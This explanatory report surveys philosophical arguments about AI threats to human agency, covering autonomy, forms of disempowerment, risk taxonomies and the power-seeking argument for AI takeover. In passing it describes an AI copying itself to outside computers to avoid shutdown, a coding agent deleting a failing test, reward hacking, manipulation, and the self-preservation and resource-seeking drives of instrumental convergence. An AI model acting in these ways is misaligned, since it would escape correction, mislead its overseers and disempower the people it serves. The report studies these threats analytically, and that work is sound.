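# Threats from Artificial Intelligence to Human Agency: The Philosophical Arguments

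## What is human agency, and what would it mean to lose it?

Human agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own aims and act on them effectively. Advanced artificial intelligence could weaken that capacity in several ways, and philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers disagree about which are plausible and how bad each would be. AI systems might seize power, or a small group of people might use AI to seize it. Firms and governments might hand so much work to machines that ordinary people lose their influence without anyone planning it. Individuals who rely on AI for advice might end up with weaker judgement, or with wishes that are no longer entirely their own.

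Such worries date back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity (Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and from 2002 Nick Bostrom developed the idea systematically in philosophy. The concerns have since broadened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, separates loss of control from risks to human autonomy. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Risks to autonomy arise because AI use may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, which even quite ordinary software could do.

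### Agency and autonomy

In philosophy, an agent is, very generally, a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard conception, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that ties agency to intentional action, usually action for a reason. Suppose a woman intentionally turns on a light and, by doing so, unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is also her action, because it came about through something she did intentionally.

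People fear losing more than the ability to do things on purpose. A prisoner who decides to read instead of sleeping has that ability, and so would nearly everyone in a world where machines made all the large decisions. By that standard, hardly any scenario short of death would count as a loss of agency. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their motives and have desires about their desires, as a smoker may want not to want cigarettes. Human agency, as defined at the start, requires both this kind of reflection and effectiveness, and the prisoner has little effectiveness however carefully he reflects.

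Autonomy, which is closely related to agency, means governing oneself by values and reasons that are one's own, with real options to act on them. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency, which AI could affect in different ways. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are really her own or the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency, in Prunkl's narrower sense, concerns whether she can make choices, carry them out and take charge of the important parts of her life, which requires certain freedoms and some options worth having.

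The two can fail separately. A woman who is refused a loan by an automated system still wants to open her shop, but she has lost a means of doing so. A man whose social media feed keeps him scrolling for longer than he would approve of on reflection has lost no options, and the problem is what he has come to want. *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, also by Prunkl, discusses both kinds of case. Authenticity is the harder of the two to define, because everyone's values come from somewhere and philosophers have not agreed on what makes some of them a person's own and others imposed.

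Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, for a system that operates without human control. Researchers on AI often blur the distinction between agency and autonomy. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats "agent" and "autonomy" as almost interchangeable, since autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. Prunkl argues that people need not lose autonomy as machines gain it, though the shared word can suggest otherwise. In one example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he likes. She has delegated a task but has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask. The same is true of delegating a task to an AI system, provided that the choice to delegate is voluntary and informed.

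Sarah might depend on John because she has no time to shop and no real alternative to him. Prunkl replies that dependence is not in itself the problem either. People depend on electricity and on each other, and hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy required independence. Prunkl asks instead whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. On this account, AI threatens autonomy through the way people use it, the setting in which they deploy it and the unpredictability of some systems.

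The argument shows that delegating a decision is different from losing agency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "loss of human agency and autonomy" partly as humans delegating key decisions to AI systems. If Prunkl is right, that definition equates the two too quickly. But Sarah's case is easy, since she can do her own shopping next week. A hospital that lets an AI system read its scans and then dismisses its radiologists cannot easily take the work back, and its original consent counts for less each year. Prunkl mentions a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that would solve this problem by having humans freely choose which decisions to delegate and keep the ability to reverse the choice. Prunkl also points out that "humans" is ambiguous here, since it might mean the users of a system, its operators, the citizens of a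 country or everybody, and each reading requires very different safeguards.

### Individuals, groups and wellbeing

The ambiguity matters because groups can have agency too. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right. A parliament, for example, can pass a budget, which no member could do alone. Collective agency is people's capacity to form and carry out aims together, and it can fail while individual agency survives. If AI systems drew up all of a country's laws and no vote could alter them, citizens might still freely choose their jobs, partners and pastimes, but they would have no collective control over how they were governed. Individual agency can also fail while collective agency survives, as when a democracy at war votes for conscription and carries it out, and a conscript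 who voted against it loses control of his life for two years.

Agency also differs from wellbeing, if wellbeing means health, comfort and contentment. An elderly man whose family has quietly taken over all his decisions may be healthy, comfortable and cheerful but have almost no agency left. A woman who gives up a good salary to nurse her dying father may be exhausted and getting poorer, yet she is doing exactly what she has decided to do. Some philosophers count self-direction as part of a good life, so for them the two ideas overlap, but even they can grant that the elderly man is comfortable. Evidence that AI makes people happier or richer therefore cannot by itself show that their agency is safe.

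### Power, and three ways of losing it

People need power to act effectively, but social theorists have argued for decades over how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts many of their definitions into two groups. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, a definition from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Power-to is the capacity to achieve a broad range of things. Hanna Pitkin defended power-to partly on etymological grounds, since "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able".

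Theorists dispute how power-to and power-over are related. Amy Allen and, in his later work, Steven Lukes treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will on other people. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the concepts are fundamentally different. On either view, people can lose power-to without anyone gaining power over them, as a farmer does when his well runs dry.

Power-over also does not always harm the people under it. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), Allen objected that feminist accounts emphasised either domination or empowerment and neglected the other. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) takes up Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, so the players do things they would not otherwise do. The players have consented to this, and the coach uses this power to hone their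 skills, help them bond and advance their careers and wellbeing. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them, since if anything their power-to has grown. If the coach instead ran the same drills for the benefit of a betting syndicate, under contracts that no player could leave, the players would have good reason to complain even though their orders were the same.

Bales uses the two senses of power to separate three forms of human disempowerment, which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

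A person is dominated when another has illegitimate power over them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks one factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. If an AI system controls a country's electricity grid and payment network, for example, and ministers sign whatever it puts in front of them because refusing would bring a blackout, the system is actively dominating them. On the republican view of freedom, which Bales associates with Philip Pettit, the domination starts earlier, as soon as the system *could* cut the electricity at will, even if it never does. Some people deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Bales takes no side and concentrates on active domination, where he thinks further work is most useful.

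Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. It is a loss of power-to, and it can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, if AI-run companies bought so much farmland and electricity that most families could no longer afford to eat or heat their homes, those families would be incapacitated.

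Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence by humanity as a whole over the direction of civilisation. People might live comfortably and see their friends while AI systems decide what gets built, which research goes ahead and how societies change over the centuries. Under Bales's strict definition, a human dictator who decided everything would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still play the central role, even though nearly everyone alive would have lost their say. Power concentration, in which control passes to a small group of people, firms or states, should therefore count as a separate threat.

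Extinction would plausibly lead to disenfranchisement, because people who do not exist generally have no influence. Bales notes that disenfranchisement could also make extinction more likely, because many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues. He mostly leaves open how bad each form of disempowerment would be, but remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control.

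His three forms fit Prunkl's agency dimension well but her authenticity dimension poorly. A person could have food, friends, a vote and no master, and still hold opinions that a persuasive AI system had instilled in her. Bales recognises that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs. He declines to call this disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. It seems better to treat manipulation as a separate kind of loss, because its victims might not notice any loss of power.

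### AI agents, misalignment and existential catastrophe

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan towards a goal, adapt as it works through a task with several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition and lists creating files, acting on the web and passing work to other agents as examples. A program that compares flights, books a seat and rebooks when the airline cancels is clearly an agent, while one that only suggests flights when asked is barely one.

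Agency of this sort comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, ranks systems by autonomy, starting with those that can act only as the person directing them dictates and moving up through those that can carry out a single automated task. Chai and Railton list seven capacities rather than using a single scale: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations about what an action will lead to, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has several of these capacities to a small degree. Today's AI agents have much more, but Chai and Railton add that humans revise their final goals, while for now AI systems mostly work out sub-goals and plans for final goals that people set. Consciousness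 is not on the list, so an argument about what AI agents might do to human agency doesn't have to settle whether such systems have experiences.

A system is misaligned when its behaviour or goals depart from what its designers intended. Kasirzadeh traces the concern to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that do not match human intentions. For example, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test, which follows the instruction but does not give the designers the working software they wanted. But designers can also want terrible things. A surveillance system that does exactly what a secret police force built it to do is aligned in this sense, and is a disaster for everyone else's agency. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers often tie loss of control closely to misalignment, and argues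 that AI could lead to loss of control in many other ways.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kasirzadeh takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such an event differs from other disasters because it is permanent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. Bostrom's definition is broader, covering Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential for desirable development. If AI systems replaced humanity and went on to build something of great value, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but arguably not under Bostrom's.

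The definition is also hard to apply to disenfranchisement. Suppose humans permanently lost all say over civilisation but lived long and comfortable lives. Anyone who thinks self-direction is a large part of what humanity could achieve will say that this destroyed humanity's potential, but someone who measures potential in happy lives may well disagree.

### Four meanings of "risk"

"Risk" has at least four meanings, and Kasirzadeh gives an example of each. It can mean an unwanted event that may occur, as when people call power-seeking AI an existential risk. It can mean the cause of such an event, as when people say insufficient testing is a significant risk in deploying AI. It can mean a probability, as in a 5% risk that a language model answers a question incorrectly. Or it can mean an expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. If a model gives harmful medical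 advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in this sense is $5,000 per consultation.

Kasirzadeh aims to stay neutral among the four senses of "risk" and uses the causal sense for illustration. This report uses "risk" in the first sense, an unwanted event that may occur, and calls causes, probabilities and expected harms by those names. In this sense, calling AI takeover an existential risk means claiming that it could happen and would be an existential catastrophe if it did. Two people can both accept that claim even if one puts the chance of takeover at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

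## How can the threats be sorted?

"Catastrophic" describes how bad an outcome would be, "gradual" how fast it would arrive, and "structural" where it would come from. One threat can therefore be all three, although lists of AI risks often present them as rival categories. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagine companies that automate their management because their rivals are doing so. Over the years, these companies come to supply one another without human involvement, and they eventually use up the farmland and water that people need. This catastrophe would arrive gradually, and its source would be structural because competition would produce it without anyone choosing it.

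Other combinations are possible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell also discuss, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. The source was structural, but the harm was sudden and temporary. A government that spent thirty years extending AI surveillance until opposition became impossible would be causing gradual harm intentionally.

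Writers also set different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at something like several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. A regional famine that killed five million people would meet Chin's threshold but probably not Grey and Segerie's.

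The word "systemic" is more confusing, because some writers use it for a risk's source and others for its scale. Grey and Segerie call a risk systemic when it emerges from the way AI fits into large social systems and no single actor intended it. In the European Union's AI Act, a systemic risk is roughly one that comes from highly capable general-purpose models and could affect a whole society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the Act's definition and includes warfare and rogue AI among its 13 categories. An epidemic that a terrorist started with an AI model's help could therefore be systemic under the Act but misuse for Grey and Segerie, so "structural" is the safer word for the kind of source they describe.

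### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people working on AI policy commonly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people, such as a fraudster who fakes a relative's voice. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car hits someone. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

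Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an example. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

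They describe a possible equivalent for AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed one country to track another's missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if its aims were entirely defensive. AI would have made war more likely, although the fighting might not involve any AI systems.

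Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have happened if one actor had behaved differently. Misuse becomes less likely if the malicious person loses access to the technology, and an accident becomes less likely if the engineer is more careful. In many other situations, changing any one actor's behaviour would barely change the danger. Suppose a newspaper refuses to replace its reporters with AI after its rivals have halved their costs by doing so. It may close, and its readers will get automated news anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

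Structural harm arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among many actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's failure. It matters for human agency because people can each choose freely and still collectively lose something none of them chose to give up.

One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples suggests that people can be at fault for a structural harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

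The engineers were surely at fault, and more capable ones might have helped, but the same pressure would have tempted their replacements. In the submarine case, AI changes the structure, while in the Uber case an existing structure makes an AI system more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want policymakers to look for both kinds of effect.

Other writers have since turned this perspective into a third category. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, borrows the division and describes systemic harm as coming from neither a single agent nor a single acute event. The second condition would exclude sudden events such as the flash crash or a nuclear war that began in an afternoon, although both could have structural causes. It therefore seems better to keep speed out of the definition.

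### Sorting by who is responsible

Critch and Russell sort societal harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They base this classification on the fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The answers at each branch cover all cases, so every harm should fit in some category.

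They identify six types. If no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology, the type is diffusion of responsibility, as in the flash crash. Otherwise, the type depends on what the technology's creators intended and on the outcome.

Some impacts are bigger than expected. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, a company tests an advice chatbot on individuals, and the chatbot then spreads to half of all young adults. It tells whole groups of friends to get distance from their stress, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. Other impacts are worse than expected. In another story, an email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it suggests. Nervous users send more of the suggested replies, so the assistant gradually makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful.

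Willful indifference covers a company that keeps offering a product because it is profitable, even though staff suspect it is harming users. The two remaining types involve deliberate harm. Criminal weaponization would include reprogramming a delivery drone to carry explosives, and state weaponization is the same kind of misuse by governments.

Critch and Russell wanted a complete list, but they argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but do neither. Separating "bigger than expected" from "worse than expected" does suggest interventions. For example, if a bot persuades one person to eat lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would produce a dangerous crowd. The advice is fine, so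 the remedy is to make the system sensitive to how many copies are running.

### Decisive and accumulative paths

Kasirzadeh compares two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

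Kasirzadeh drew this distinction because researchers usually treat existential risks separately from social risks, such as misinformation and surveillance. They tell the two kinds apart by how far the harm would spread and whether people could recover from it, and they seldom examine whether one kind could turn into the other.

The two hypotheses do not exactly match "fast" and "slow", because the accumulative path ends in a sudden collapse, and a slow loss of human influence that never led to a collapse would fit neither definition. Grey and Segerie use the names of the two hypotheses more narrowly, to classify only systemic risks. They list power concentration, mass unemployment and human enfeeblement among the accumulative ones.

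### The MIT AI Risk Repository

So many lists of AI risks now exist that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere have made a catalogue of them. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks taken from 74 frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. One aim of the catalogue is to sort out inconsistent vocabulary. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

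The Repository has two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the harm occurred before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The researchers built each taxonomy from the published classification that fitted best, revising it when risks did not fit. They coded each risk as its original source presented it, so the Repository shows where writers think harms come from, which may not be where they actually come from.

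One subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, which can be as harmless as Sarah's shopping, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. People might then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled".

*The AI Risk Repository*, a preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), places this subdomain under human-computer interaction, next to overreliance. A later revision covered 1,612 risks and put 3% of them in the subdomain, drawn from a third of the documents. Other threats to agency fall under different headings. Power centralisation, under socioeconomic harm, accounted for 4% of risks, and AI systems pursuing their own goals, under system safety, for 7%. Anyone who looked only at the subdomain with "agency" in its name would therefore miss much of the relevant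 work. The percentages measure how often writers list a risk, which is weak evidence of how likely it is.

### One case under every scheme

Suppose a country's welfare ministry hands decisions about disability benefits to an AI system. The system is faster than the caseworkers and makes fewer mistakes, so the ministry lets the caseworkers go. The ministry starts writing new rules in a form that only the system can apply, and the appeals tribunal comes to rely on the system's records. Ten years later, parliament votes to return the decisions to people. By then nobody at the ministry knows how to make them, and claimants would go unpaid for months while it recruited and trained staff, so the system keeps making the decisions despite the vote.

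In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms this is neither misuse nor an accident, because nobody meant any harm and the system worked as intended. It is structural if the treasury was cutting every budget and any minister would have made the same savings, because then the pressure explains the loss. But if a cautious minister could have kept up the skills of two hundred caseworkers, one person could have prevented the loss, and the case looks more like an ordinary political mistake, which has no obvious place in their scheme.

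How Critch and Russell would classify this case depends largely on whether the state counts as one institution. If it does, the outcome was worse than expected, or a case of willful indifference if officials had read warnings and ignored them. If the ministry, the treasury, the tribunal and the contractor that built the system each made a reasonable choice, and only the combination caused the harm, responsibility was diffuse.

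Losing control of one benefits system is far from an existential catastrophe, so on its own it fits neither of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses. It could be one of the smaller disruptions on the accumulative path, especially if people also lost control of tax collection, policing and the courts.

Someone coding the case for the Repository would probably record a human cause, an unintentional outcome and timing after deployment. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is the obvious subdomain, though "governance failure" would also fit.

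Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a fixed class. The dimensions are intent, competency (whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), the entity responsible, the number of agents involved, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether the harm is a direct or a knock-on effect. The benefits case would be unintentional, a joint product of people and AI, and a knock-on effect of saving money on staff. It would also count as competent, because the ministry lost its ability to decide as a result of the system doing its job well. A less reliable system might have forced the ministry to keep its caseworkers. Speed is not one of the seven dimensions, although Chin discusses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

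Suppose instead that the contractor deliberately designed the rule format so that no one else could read it and the ministry could never leave. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would presumably call this misuse, and the Repository's entry for intent would change. Critch and Russell's closest label, willful indifference, doesn't quite fit because the contractor wanted to trap the ministry. The claimants and voters have lost the same things as before, so the subdomain would not change.

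The schemes agree about the clearest cases of deliberate human harm. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, that counts as misuse, criminal weaponization or an intentional human act, depending on the scheme. They disagree more about AI systems that pursue their own goals. If a system secretly copies itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition makes this an accident, because the designers did not intend it. In the Repository, it could be an intentional act by an AI, because an outcome is intentional there if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. Grey and Segerie put such cases in a separate class, misalignment, and treat accidents as a factor that worsens every kind of risk. Their scheme is easier to apply to AI takeover, because it is odd to call a successful plan an accident.

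### Do the classes hold up?

The classes overlap. Grey and Segerie concede that most risks arise from a combination of factors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work and notes that its structural categories overlap with misuse and accidents. It adds that one could reserve "structural" for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries. It is therefore more useful to look for structural causes in every case than to treat structural risks as a separate class.

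Critch and Russell's tree gives each harm one place, but only after someone has decided which institution is responsible, and that was the hard part in the benefits case. The Causal Taxonomy also allows only one entry per factor, so Slattery and colleagues had to put 21% of the coded risks under "other" because the source was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. Many of the cases that matter for agency are mixed in this way, since delegation needs both a person who hands over a decision and a system that makes it.

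Some people also complain that negligence fits neither misuse nor accident, because a negligent company does not intend harm but could have prevented it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the author to be making this complaint. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that someone can be very much to blame for an "accident". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The dispute is partly about words, and Critch and Russell avoid some of it by making willful indifference a separate type.

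They also say that diffusion of responsibility is meant to catch anything their other five types leave out. This makes the list less likely to omit a threat but also less informative, since the same type covers both a market crash lasting minutes and the automation of an entire economy. The Repository has a different limit: its compilers worked from existing frameworks, so it cannot include a threat that nobody has listed. Only 7% of those frameworks include risks from interactions among many AI systems, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that future taxonomies may need to cover such neglected risks more fully.

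The most serious gap concerns losses that people accept gladly. Suppose capable, well-meaning AI systems ran a society very well, with everyone's consent. Nobody would have misused the systems, nothing would have malfunctioned, and competitive pressure need not have forced anyone to adopt them. Deciding whether this arrangement is a harm requires an argument about what is valuable in human life, which a scheme that traces harms to their sources does not provide.

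The choice of scheme favours some remedies over others, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. People who worry about misuse tend to propose restricting access to the technology or reviewing research before publication, while those who worry about accidents want systems that are more robust and easier to interpret. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also want shared norms and institutions, designed with help from historians and social scientists. Chin ties measures directly to the dimensions, such as identity checks on customers to address intentional harm.

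In the benefits case, someone thinking about misuse would look for a contractor to sue, and someone thinking about accidents would retest the software. Someone thinking about structure might propose a law requiring every agency to keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. Only that law would have helped in the original story. The Repository places lost agency under human-computer interaction, which might suggest better screens and training for users, but these would not help a ministry with no caseworkers left.

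A taxonomy can reasonably favour some remedies, and Critch and Russell think its purpose is to guide that choice. Bales notes that dividing harms is partly a practical matter, since one could separate Monday's disinformation from Tuesday's, but nobody would find it useful. The danger is in using a single scheme for everything. A regulator whose forms covered only misuse and accidents would not learn of harms that fit neither category, such as the newspaper's closure.

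A purely structural view has its own danger, because it gives everyone an excuse. The minister can say that any minister would have done the same, and may be right. Structural remedies also usually require many actors to move together, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching authority exists to make countries do this. A minister's caution is therefore still worth having while there is no treaty.

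### The main threats compared

Threats can be sorted by what people would lose, as well as by source and speed. The table describes these losses using the forms of disempowerment and the idea of authenticity introduced earlier. It also gives the usual source of each threat, though most could arise in other ways.

| Threat | Main source | Speed | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems, often with competitive pressure to deploy them too early | Usually sudden, though preparation could take years | Influence over civilisation, and possibly the means of daily life or life itself |
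| Accumulative catastrophe | Misuse, accidents and structural harms that make one another worse | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse | Working institutions, and in the end humanity's long-term potential |
| Gradual disempowerment | Structural, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | Slow | Influence over civilisation, and later perhaps the means of daily life |
| Power concentration | Deliberate action by a few people, firms or states, or structural advantages that favour them | Either | Most people's say in how they live together, and their freedom from domination |
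| Manipulation | Misuse by those who control AI systems, or systems that learn to manipulate without instructions | Usually slow | Authenticity, since beliefs and wishes are no longer fully people's own |
| Weaker skill and judgement | Voluntary reliance on AI, with structural pressure from employers and rivals | Slow | The ability to decide and act well without help |
| Life under capable, well-meaning AI | Possibly none of the usual sources, since the systems work as intended and people may consent | Either | Self-direction, and perhaps the sense that one's efforts matter |

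## Why might AI systems try to take power?

An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power and disempower humanity, would require systems that seek power in the first place. Hardly anyone would ask for such a system. The usual reason for expecting one anyway is that power is useful for almost any purpose, including harmless ones. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate, call this worry the Problem of Power-Seeking and set it out through four questions. Their answers can be written as an argument:

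1. Some advanced AI systems will seek power, because power would help them achieve their goals.
2. Some of these systems will succeed in getting a great deal of it.
3. AI systems with that much power could cause a catastrophe for humans.
4. People will build and deploy such systems despite the danger.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the argument as a reason to take catastrophe seriously, not as proof that it will happen. Philosophers have mostly disputed the claim that AI systems would seek power. That claim assumes that the systems will have goals, that those goals may differ from what anyone intended, and that pursuing them will involve getting power.

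### Would AI systems have goals at all?

Some AI systems, such as translation programs, don't have goals that would lead them to resist being switched off. But Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a detailed version of the power-seeking argument in 2022, expects developers to build systems that have goals, because such systems can carry out complex tasks in the real world. Training a system on a hard task might also give it a goal that nobody designed, if pursuing a goal is the best way to do the task.

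Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could build advanced AI without goals in this sense, and that they should. A law firm might use one system to draft contracts, another to check them and a third to arrange meetings, none of which would pursue anything beyond the request it was given. Drexler may be right that this is possible, but companies have not limited themselves to such systems. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally. Many customers would also rather have one agent that finishes a job than three tools they must coordinate themselves. Drexler's view is therefore more useful as a proposal to developers than as a prediction of what they will build.

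According to a more theoretical argument, advanced systems must have goals because they would otherwise be easy to exploit. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until its money ran out. Proponents of these "coherence arguments" claim that a system can avoid such traps only by maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value it places on each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Elliott Thornley and Bales have each replied that avoiding exploitation is less closely tied to maximising expected utility than it is in simple versions of the argument. Even if the argument works, it does not establish what the system would value, and a system whose main goal was to do nothing would have little use for power.

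### Could a very intelligent system have a terrible goal?

Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal. If the thesis is true, we cannot assume that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would have the wisdom to leave people alone.

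Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in 2021 that the power-seeking argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and they accept that the thesis might hold for it. General intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. They think that only a system with general intelligence would threaten humanity, and that such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might well give up the goal of making paperclips. On their view, the argument relies on the instrumental sense to show that an AI could have any goal and on the general sense to show that it would be dangerous.

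Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity. They also point out that the danger depends on particular abilities, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons or making money on the stock market. A system with those abilities would be dangerous even if it never questioned its goals. Müller and Cannon would have to show that no system could have those abilities without also being able to reflect on its goals, and the rest of their argument does not show this.

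Orthogonality shows at most that intelligent systems *could* have terrible goals. As Ben Goertzel has pointed out, safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, and human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all influence those goals.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task without instructions on how to do it and receives a reward signal. The training process then adjusts the system so that it earns more reward next time. This can go wrong in at least two ways.

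In reward misspecification, designers accidentally reward behaviour they do not want. For example, researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to keep collecting points by steering in circles instead of finishing the race.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations it met during training. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to places without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though this now wasted effort. Its training had not distinguished between always collecting shields and collecting them only when monsters were around.

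Neither system sought power, and both mistakes were easy to spot, but the examples support the narrower claim that a system can competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They also help answer the objection that people control what they build and can simply leave out dangerous goals. Developers can leave out a wrong goal only if they notice it before it matters, and nothing in the shield-collector's training revealed that its goal was wrong.

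### Does every goal lead to power?

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why a system with an unintended goal might seek power. The thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. A system whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

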